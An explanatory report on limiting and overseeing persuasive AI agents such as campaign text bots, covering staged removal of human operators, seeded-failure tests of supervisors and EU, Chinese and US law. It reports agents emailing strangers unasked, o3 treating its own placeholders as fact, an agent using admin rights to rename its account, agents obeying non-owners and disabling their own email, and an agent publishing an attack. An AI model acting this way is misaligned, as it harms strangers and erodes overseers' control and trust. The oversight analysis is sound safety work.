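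On Christmas Day 2025, Sage gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the logs to reconstruct what happened next. An agent found the email address of Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, in public code records, and six minutes later it had sent him a long thank-you message. Pike was furious, and fact-checking the message would not have helped him. Willison argues that errors in such emails are to be expected, and that the real fault was letting agents write to strangers without review.

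AI Village then instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email. Its co-creator, Adam Binksmith, conceded that it should probably have given that instruction when the agents began writing to charities. After complaints, the agents switched to building a prototype for people who opt in, according to an AI Village summary in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*.

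Willison at first thought taking away the email accounts would work much better than an instruction, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere. A text agent doesn't need a browser, and its delivery software can block messages to anyone who hasn't written first, whatever the model produces.

Requiring a person to write the opening message greatly reduces how many people unreviewed text can reach. The agent's own words then reach only the people who reply, who were about one in a hundred in Wisconsin, rather than everyone contacted. According to Eric Wilson, most campaigns already have a person write the first text, so this limit would require little change. The opening text can still annoy people, but at least a person has read it.

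### Memory between conversations

AI Village also shows how a false belief can persist in an agent's notes. One agent's memory contained both Heifer's refusal and the claim of social proof, but the agent kept writing emails based on the claim. Tekofsky suspects that another model, o3, invented details as placeholders and later treated them as real because shortening its notes had removed the warning that they were made up.

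A deployer can prevent this by starting every conversation from the approved material alone. The system still needs a record of who opted out or was in crisis last week, or it will text them again. Checks on conversations also need linked records. The deployer can meet both needs by keeping these records in the delivery and monitoring software, where the agent can't use them to argue. Staff can still have the voter file, which is part of what campaigns are paying for, but the agent can't continue from an earlier conversation.

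Clearing an agent's memory does not fix a fault in its instructions. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failures, also in task agents. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Powers beyond talking

An agent that can take payments, publish posts or change accounts can do damage that can't be undone by sending another message. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was. Logged in as an administrator, it changed the name on its own account to the colleague's, sent the question to a different person, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Without administrator rights, the agent would only have failed to find the code.

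*Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, found agents obeying people who didn't own them and modifying files. One disabled its own email program to protect sensitive information, without properly checking that the information was gone. MJ Rathbun could publish its attack only because its deployer had given it the means. None of these agents was deployed to persuade people, but removing an agent's ability to take an action works the same way for any agent. A fundraising agent can send a link to a payment page instead of taking card details. Some donors won't click, and others will change their minds in the extra minute, which is arguably a benefit.

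Companies seem quite willing to accept scope limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a practitioner survey covering 86 agents in use or on trial. Developers often gave agents read-only access or the same permissions as the person using them. Agents that dealt with the public had particularly tight limits, such as fixed sequences of actions, searches confined to chosen documents, and human approval at critical steps.

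In the same survey, 68 per cent of agents ran at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47 per cent ran fewer than five. Only 60 of the 86 answers covered this question, so the 68 per cent is about 41 systems. The abstract gives the limit as "at most 10" steps, but the body gives it as "fewer than 10". The chart behind the figure counts steps before "user intervention", and the user may be the customer, so the figure doesn't prove that most companies keep an operator close by. A text agent that looks up an answer, sends it and waits for the voter's next message has taken two or three steps, even if nobody on the campaign's staff ever sees the conversation.

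The sample also leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and about half the agents served the company's own employees. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how developers work rather than as fixed rates. They did not measure whether the limits prevented harm, so the survey is better evidence that the limits are practical than that they are effective.

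A deployer can also prevent an agent from editing its own instructions by making the file read-only. The evidence for doing this comes mainly from the case of MJ Rathbun, an agent whose deployer blamed drift in the instruction file but couldn't prove it. Most deployers would lose almost nothing by adopting this limit. In Pan's survey, people wrote the instructions for 79 per cent of agents, sometimes with a language model's help, and only 9 per cent of systems used software to optimise them automatically.

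### Ranking the limits

The table ranks these limits by the strength of the evidence that they would reduce harm from a persuasive agent. Nobody has tested any of them in a controlled trial on a campaign's agent, so even the highest rankings are based on inference.

| Rank | Limit | Best evidence | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Topics and approved claims | Large persuasion experiments, and Tessa | The experiments didn't test the limit itself | Weaker persuasion, unanswered questions |
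| 2 | No claims to be human | The Reddit comments and Big sis Billie | No comparison with an honest agent | Small, unless the agent speaks as the candidate |
| 3 | No first contact | The AI Village emails | One experiment with unusually free agents | Small |
| 4 | No powers beyond talking | Failures of task agents | Mostly analogy | Some lost donations |
| 5 | Conversation length | Claude conversations | Lin's accuracy results point the other way | Up to one conversation in five cut short |
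| 6 | Excluding vulnerable people | Measured rates of vulnerability | Software may not recognise them in time | About 1 per cent of other people excluded |
| 7 | No memory between conversations | AI Village agents' notes | A few anecdotes | Less continuity |
| 8 | No editing of instructions | MJ Rathbun | One case with an unconfirmed cause | Almost none |
| Unranked | Fallback state | Self-driving vehicles | Only analogy | Someone to answer the contact |

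A deployer shouldn't adopt the limits in this order. Software can almost always stop an agent from editing a file, taking a payment or texting a stranger, and limits that are reliable and easy to implement need little evidence to justify them. Recognising a forbidden topic or a person in crisis takes judgement, which software often gets wrong, so those limits need testing before anyone relies on them. Even an agent that respects every limit in the table can still describe one candidate more warmly than the other.

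## What should a trial show before the live operator is withdrawn?

Staff can test an agent's limits and kill switch on their own phones, but eventually the agent has to talk to the public. The cautious way to start is to withdraw the operator in stages. Staff first approve messages before they are sent, then supervise conversations live, then read all the records soon afterwards, and finally read only a sample. The move from live supervision to reading records removes the live operator, so it needs the strongest evidence.

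Before the trial begins, the deployer should decide what result at each step allows the next step and what result sends the agent back. Otherwise a manager who is paying people to read thousands of transcripts will be tempted to stop the review as soon as nothing bad has happened for a while. The thresholds in this table are only examples for a campaign's text agent.

| Stage | What the person does | What allows the next step | What sends the agent back |
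|---|---|---|---|
| Message approval | Approves each message before it goes out | No seriously harmful draft in 300 conversations | Nowhere to go back to: staff repair the agent and restart the count |
| Live supervision | Watches, and can change or end a conversation | No serious harm or rescue in 3,000 conversations, and proof that operators notice errors | One serious harm or rescue |
| Full review | Reads every record within a day | No serious harm in 3,000 more conversations | One serious harm, or a new model |
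| Sampling | Reads 5 to 10 per cent of records | Last stage | One serious harm, a rise in the monitor's alarms, or a new model or audience |

Medicine has the best-documented examples of this practice, although its agents mostly advise or treat people rather than persuade them.

### A doctor watching every chat

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a Google chatbot called AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Google's parent company paid for the study. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent but non-emergency appointments described their problem to AMIE in a text chat, up to five days before seeing a doctor. AMIE asked questions and then suggested possible diagnoses for the patients to discuss at the appointment.

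One of seven physicians watched each chat live on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, and could interrupt it. The physicians were told to stop a chat if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, significant distress caused by the AI, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. They never stopped one, but in three cases the physician did say something to the patient. One checked for a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, and one explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

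The researchers also paused recruitment after the first ten patients while hospital staff read the transcripts and other data to check that the supervision was working. A campaign could copy this pause with almost no extra effort.

The study had one supervisor per conversation, which few campaigns would pay for. It is good evidence that AMIE is workable under close supervision, but it doesn't show that AMIE can run without a supervisor. Brodeur and colleagues ask for larger trials that keep humans closely involved.

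### Therabot

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, is closer to a persuasive agent, because therapy tries to change how people think and behave. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the number of participants as 106, presumably counting only those who got the chatbot. Therabot reduced symptoms more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

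Jacobson, one of the researchers, personally monitored all the messages in the Therabot trial, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Staff contacted participants if Therabot replied inappropriately or if there was an immediate safety concern. By then the participant might already have read the reply, so the arrangement resembled full review more than live supervision. Brodeur and colleagues describe the rate of safety interventions in this trial as low, but Heinz told MedPath that no generative AI agent was ready to run fully autonomously in mental health care. The trial tested Therabot together with the people monitoring its messages, so the benefits might not persist without them.

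How soon people read the records matters too. Brodeur and colleagues mention that a physician had to rate every reply from Alan Health's chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. A patient could still act on bad advice in that time, but probably wouldn't have taken the wrong pills for a week.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah planned in advance how to withdraw its reviewers. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process prescription renewals for about 190 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

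The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no score that Doctronic must reach before the next phase and no rule for returning to an earlier one. The state can end the agreement at any time, and officials may modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks, according to News From The States. But without a required score, it is unclear what would count as missing a benchmark. The number of patients is a poor substitute, since a dangerous system would also reach 250 patients.

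Even the figure of 250 reviews is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The agreement's list of medicines uses at least nine categories, so the total could be 2,250 or more.

Perrone (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to full automation soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). But the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Doctronic later told the state that it received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Who renews your prescription?*). If the threshold applies to completed renewals in each category, at most two categories could have reached it. The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. By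 October, its programme had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. If the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Doctronic's headline figure of 97 per cent agreement counts a case if either physician approved it. This is a reasonable way to allow for disagreement between doctors, but it gives the more favourable figure, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. A deployer who chooses the measure after seeing the results will usually find one that supports moving to the next step.

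By September, both physicians had disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, that is more than 2 per cent of the completed total. Doctronic reports no adverse events, presumably because the physicians stopped the doubtful renewals before they reached a pharmacy. The absence of adverse events therefore shows how well the AI and the physicians work together. To predict what will happen without the physicians, the state has to count what they prevented. The 13 disagreements are a good reason to keep the physicians for now.

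When 11 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defended it by pointing out that a physician reviews every refill in the first phase. Utah will not be able to use that defense in the second phase.

### The rule of three

A trial with no harmful conversations doesn't show that the rate of harm is zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the conversations are independent. The chance of n harmless conversations in a row is:

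(1 − p)ⁿ

A deployer who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the rate at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If n conversations contain no harmful event, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

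| Conversations without a harmful event | The rate is probably below | Time at 150 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the AMIE study) | 3 in 100 | Less than a day |
| 250 (Utah's first phase, if nothing went wrong) | 1.2 in 100 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.5 years |

At Vector Political's busiest estimated rate, a campaign could rule out harms that occur in more than 1 in 1,000 conversations in about three weeks. Reading the conversations at 4 minutes each would take 200 hours. But a rate just under 1 in 1,000 could still mean almost 30 harmed people in 30,000 conversations. A campaign could tolerate that many clumsy replies, but not that many suicides. No single campaign could run a trial long enough to rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. For harms that are both rare and severe, the deployer has to rely on limiting the agent's scope, deliberately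 trying to cause the harm in testing, or keeping the operator.

A good agent can also fail the trial. If its true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000 conversations, it has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one harmful conversation in 3,000. A deployer who finds this too strict can decide beforehand to allow one, but the trial then needs about 4,700 conversations to support the same limit. Restarting the count after each failure until the agent completes a clean run is much worse, because an agent that causes harm in 1 conversation in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time and will pass if given enough attempts. A restart makes sense only when staff have found and repaired the fault.

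### When old results stop counting

The rule applies only if the later conversations resemble the ones in the trial. A new model version breaks this condition. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow. They expected little loss of performance and may well have been right. But each version had only about 50 conversations, which on their own support the conclusion that the rate of harm is below 6 in 100, not that it is below 3 in 100.

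Trial results describe the system as it was before any later repair or improvement. Doctronic's physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it referred to them for clinical reasons, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients, but the existing reviews cover a more cautious system than the one patients would then use. A small change might need testing in only a few hundred new conversations, while a new model should go back to live supervision. A campaign that can't repeat the trial should ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed until the election.

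A new audience can matter as much. The AMIE study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care, and it required patients to use a computer instead of a phone. Two of the 114 who started still turned out to be pregnant or to want help with their mental health, having given a different reason for the appointment. Seven more dropped out over technical trouble or departures from the study's procedure, and five because the system failed. The study therefore counted only the 100 conversations that worked. A deployer should count every conversation that starts, because a voter whose chat breaks down may be the one who needed help.

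The audience's questions also change with the season. Three thousand conversations in June will contain very few questions about when the polls close, so they provide almost no evidence of how the agent will answer on election day.

People who try to provoke the agent are even harder to cover in a trial. The AMIE patients knew that a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think probably discouraged them from testing the system's limits. In Utah, outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users. That judgment may be fair for patients who want their usual pills, but a political agent will attract opponents who want an embarrassing screenshot. One of them may try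 fifty wordings and publish the one that works, so the failure rate among ordinary voters doesn't predict this risk. The deployer has to hire people to attack the agent and measure how long it withstands them.

Finally, the reviewers may be unable to see the harm. In 10 of the 98 AMIE cases that researchers could follow up, the eventual diagnosis was not on AMIE's list. A supervisor watching the chat could hardly have known this, because the researchers settled the diagnosis from patients' records eight weeks after the appointment. The patients all saw a doctor, so the omissions may have hurt nobody. In Utah, researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic note that public documents don't show that the AI can see patients' laboratory results. The company's physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If that information lacked a worrying blood test, the AI and both physicians could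 agree and all be wrong.

A campaign also can't tell from a transcript what the voter believed or did afterwards. It could phone a sample of voters a week later and ask where and when they plan to vote. This would catch some false beliefs, but only on the topics the caller asks about.

### Was the agent safe, or did nobody notice?

AMIE's supervisors never stopped a chat, either because the chats were safe or because the supervisors missed something. We can't tell which from the number of stops, and people tend to pay less attention when a system seems reliable. Three other physicians rated each conversation afterwards and gave very few poor marks, mostly for incomplete family or medical histories. An obvious mistake is therefore unlikely, but the supervisor and all three raters could have missed a subtle one.

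A more direct test is for the deployer to hide test conversations with known errors, called seeded failures, among the real ones. If the supervisors catch 45 out of 50 and rarely intervene in the real conversations, that is good evidence that the agent is safe, at least from errors like the planted ones. If they catch only 20, the trial has mostly shown that the supervisors miss errors.

The result also means that the rule of three needs adjusting when supervisors miss some harmful conversations. If they catch only a share s of them, a trial of n conversations in which they find none supports an upper limit of 3/(n × s) on the rate of harmful conversations, instead of 3/n.

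| Share of planted failures caught | What 3,000 conversations with no harm found would support |
|---|---|
| 100% | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | Below 1 in 900 |
| 40% | Below 1 in 400 |
| 10% | Below 1 in 100 |

The 40 per cent row is realistic, since the programmers who checked a coding agent's work fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. A supervisor that poor would raise the number of conversations the trial needs from 3,000 to 7,500. The share it catches is also an estimate, and catching 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 80 per cent. A careful deployer would use the lower figure.

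Planted errors must never reach a real voter. During message approval, software can insert a bad draft and block it even if the reviewer approves it. During live supervision, a staff member can play the voter and talk to a separate copy of the agent that has the wrong polling hours. Earlier tests of AMIE similarly used actors as patients. For later review, staff can add altered transcripts to those being reviewed. This should continue for as long as anyone reads a sample, because sampling alone misses a lot. If ten harmful conversations happen in a month, a 5 per cent sample has only a 40 per cent chance of including at least one, and a 10 per cent sample has a 65 per cent chance.

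The planted errors should include kinds that are hard to spot, and each kind should be scored separately. Supervisors might catch nearly every wrong poll closing time but almost no answers that flatter the campaign's candidate. The trial would then support removing the operator for voting information, but would leave the problem of one-sided answers unresolved. Someone outside the campaign should write some of the planted errors and decide what counts as catching them, because the campaign's supervisors may see nothing wrong with a one-sided answer.

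## What does the law require?

The law can require a person to be in charge of an agent even if the agent has passed its trial. Whether it does depends on where the people the agent talks to live and what the deployer wants them to do.

### Europe: agents that seek votes

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes software whose output voters never encounter directly, such as a tool for organising campaign staff.

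A campaign's text agent meets both conditions, since its purpose is to win votes and voters read what it writes. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. The high-risk category does not cover a neutral chatbot that tells people, on behalf of the election authorities, where and when to vote, or a tool that drafts campaign messages for a party to review and send itself. European campaigns therefore have a good reason to have a person approve each message, since doing so may free them from the high-risk duties altogether.

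The Commission also published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. According to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by a network of pro-democracy organisations, a system falls into this category if it is meant to change votes or turnout, whether or not it works. It makes no difference who deploys the system, so in Europe a group like Defend Our Courts would have the same duties as the candidate it supports.

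EPD also reads the draft as covering general-purpose chatbots that lack a safeguard against answering election questions, though it finds this point rather hard to spot. Some of the chatbots that recommended candidates before the American midterms could be covered if they did the same in Europe. EPD expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not settle the matter, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

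Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to intervene or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a volunteer who has only read the vendor's guide would probably not qualify.

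Article 14 probably doesn't require a live operator in the sense used here. It calls for oversight of the system, not of each conversation, and the measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A manager who watched the totals and could halt the whole deployment might satisfy it without being able to join any conversation. Having nobody on duty is much harder to reconcile with the article, because it requires oversight whenever the system is in use, including at 3 a.m. if the agent is answering voters then. An automatic trip condition would not be enough by itself, since Article 14 requires oversight by people. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

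Some of the requirements are poorly suited to persuasion. Nobody can reverse a text that a voter has already read, and the experiments on complacency suggest that even people who know the danger find it difficult to stay alert.

A campaign may also take on the duties of a provider. The Act places most duties on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system. But under Article 25, anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk becomes its provider. A campaign that instructs an ordinary chatbot to win votes could therefore be responsible for the design requirements as well as the staffing. It would also assess its own compliance, since the Act lets providers of election systems do this without an outside body.

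### What applies in Europe now

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act to give Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that assess some systems were not ready. The guide lists eleven changes, none of which alters Article 14.

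Because of the delay, campaigns in France's presidential election, due in spring 2027, could use persuasive agents without any of these oversight duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that systems already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A vendor could therefore release an agent in November 2027 and argue that it is exempt. That argument would weaken with every new model the vendor installed, although it is uncertain whether a court would consider a new model a substantial modification.

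Two other parts of the Act already apply. Article 5 has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. A deployer breaks the ban on manipulative techniques only if its system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

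The manipulation ban covers a system's effects as well as its aims, so a deployer can't escape it by saying that it meant no harm. But the ban's other conditions exclude many cases. An agent that mistakenly gives the wrong closing time for the polls is not using a purposefully deceptive technique. An agent that describes its own candidate warmly and the opponent flatly may well influence a vote, but it would be hard to prove significant harm to that voter. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities either, though a lawyer might argue that it falls under a person's social situation.

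Article 50 is easier to apply. Since 2 August 2026, it has required chatbot providers to disclose that their systems are not human, as Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, unless the fact is already obvious. If a person writes the opening text and the agent takes over when the voter replies, the notice is due by the agent's first answer.

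An AI sales agent or debt collector is subject to Articles 5 and 50 but not to point 8(b), however persuasive it is. So under current plans, European law will not require a human overseer for most commercial persuasion.

### China: the human takeover that disappeared

China came closer to requiring a live operator. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Article 11 of the draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly said they were going to kill or harm themselves, and required the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required providers to cover these takeovers in their safety assessments.

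Such a rule is expensive even if nobody ever triggers it. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person available at all times takes 4.2 staff working 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave. A start-up with a few thousand users would need the same minimum as a much larger company.

*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) called the requirement understandable but "logistically complicated". It also reported a more serious objection from the scholar Jeremy Daum, who argued that people who confide in a chatbot think the conversation is private, so the sudden arrival of a stranger could make the crisis worse. His objection concerns how a person should take over and doesn't prove that takeovers fail. A provider could warn users in advance that a person may join, though some might then say less.

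Other objections concerned children's privacy. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* described a 16-year-old whose only outlet is a virtual companion and whose parent could have the whole chat history deleted.

The final rules came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They no longer require a human takeover. Under Article 13, a provider that notices extreme emotions in a user must generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures", such as offering assistance, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. Neither the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* nor the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*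 (2026) contains a takeover clause. The summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) agrees with both. The list of things a safety assessment must cover also no longer includes takeovers and now refers to "intervention management".

An unattended service could comply, because software can generate comforting words, offer a crisis line and message an emergency contact. A provider can also choose to have a person step in. Article 9 requires content-management staff in proportion to the type and scale of the service, but it doesn't require them to be on duty during conversations.

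The final version is stricter in other ways. Major financial loss now triggers the duty to intervene and contact someone, as suicidal intent does. The draft required emergency contacts only from children and older people, but the final rules direct providers to collect them from users generally. A campaign that texts strangers has no comparable list of contacts.

When a user asks to exit, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. This would forbid an agent from answering "I have to go" with one more argument. If the service presents a major safety risk, Article 24 requires the provider to restrict or suspend it and to keep the records.

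The ban on manipulation is narrower in the final text than in the draft. The draft prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. The final text prohibits inducing unreasonable decisions through emotional manipulation or other means where this harms the user's lawful rights and interests. If an agent flatters a shopper into buying a mediocre book, the shopper may have made an unreasonable decision without suffering that kind of harm.

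Most persuasive agents fall outside these rules, which cover only continuous emotional interaction and exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't involve it. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, 2026) uses continuity to distinguish one-off customer-service chats from long-term companionship.

Agents that sell by building a relationship are harder to classify. While the rules were still a draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed counting an interaction as emotional if it showed any two of three signs. As Singer and Sheehan describe them, the signs are that the system actively recognises emotions, that the results affect its replies, and that it has a structured empathetic style. The debt-collection agents that did better when they displayed a suitable emotion might meet that test, although a few calls about a late payment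 hardly count as continuous companionship.

The fines are small, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. A large company would worry far more about an order to stop the service.

### Calls and texts in the United States

For years, American law has treated human involvement in mass texting mainly as a question of whether a person sends each message. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires consent before anyone calls a mobile phone with an autodialler or with an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the law, treats a text as a call. It long regarded the ability to dial without human intervention as the defining feature of an autodialler, so campaigns had volunteers send each text by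 hand. In 2020 an FCC bureau confirmed that a platform is not an autodialler if it actually requires a person to send each text.

The rule did more to protect voters from a high volume of messages than from bad ones. A campaign would still comply with the law if a volunteer pressed "send" a thousand times without reading the messages.

In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court made human involvement much less important by holding that an autodialler must use a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts people from the voter file generally doesn't use one, whether a person or an agent writes the messages. The federal statute therefore does little to stop a campaign from replacing its volunteers with an unattended text agent.

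Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a campaign needs consent before it has an AI agent call mobile phones. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the law, shortly after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Putting a person in control doesn't remove the need for consent. In 2020, the FCC's consumer bureau applied the law to "soundboard" calls, in which a live operator chooses which recorded clips to play.

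In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the statute, so these rulings now carry less weight. A judge can now decide independently what counts as an artificial voice. It would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice doesn't, so the consent rule for AI calls looks fairly secure. The treatment of texts as calls is more open to challenge.

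States have focused on disclosure, and none of the rules described here requires a person to monitor the conversation. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to Javaid, and New Jersey may soon require disclosure when campaigns use generative AI to give out election information. Since 2019, California has also prohibited using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote.

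New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and requires services to detect signs of suicide risk, refer users to crisis help and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*. California's SB 243, in force since the start of 2026, also requires services to refer users to suicide-prevention resources. If the company knows a user is a minor, every three hours the service must suggest a break and remind them that it is an AI.

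Both states leave the crisis response to software and outside helplines. Singer and Sheehan write that California relies heavily on users' right to sue for damages, while China prescribes more of the safeguards and has officials enforce them. They also find it unclear whether the state laws cover only companions or also general-purpose chatbots that people use socially. A campaign's agent would probably fall outside both laws, even if some voters talk to it for hours.

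### Who answers for what the agent says?

A deployer can be liable for an agent's mistakes even where no statute mentions AI. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

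Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

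The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning supports Carroll's rule that the campaign is responsible for the agent's answer. A misled voter would still find it hard to win the same kind of case. Moffatt was a paying customer who could document the loss. A voter who stayed home because an agent gave the wrong closing time has lost the chance to vote, which is more important but hard to value in money, and a court might doubt that the campaign owed a stranger the same duty of care.

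Later American cases have reached different results. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. Warnings are less likely to help a deployer whose agent has convinced the user.

A federal court in Florida was more receptive to a mother's claim against Character.AI, whose companion chatbot she blamed for her teenage son's suicide. As Duan and colleagues explain, the judge declined at an early stage to hold that the First Amendment automatically protects a language model's output. The judge also allowed a product liability claim to proceed where it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the design was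 defective. If other courts take this approach, a missing stop mechanism could become evidence of a defective design, and the vendor could be liable alongside the deployer.

### Operator, stop mechanism or disclosure

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Live operator | Stop mechanism | Disclosure that it is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14, for agents that seek votes | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Human oversight, but probably not of each conversation | Yes | Not in this article |
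| EU Article 50 | Applies | No | No | Yes |
| China's draft | Replaced | Yes, when a user clearly intends suicide or self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| China's final rules, for emotional services | In force | No | Yes, for the user and the service | Yes |
| US federal law on AI voice calls | In force, with consent required | No | Callers must honour requests to stop | No |
| North Dakota and California campaign rules | In force | No | No | Yes |
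| New York and California companion laws | In force | No | No | Yes, repeatedly |

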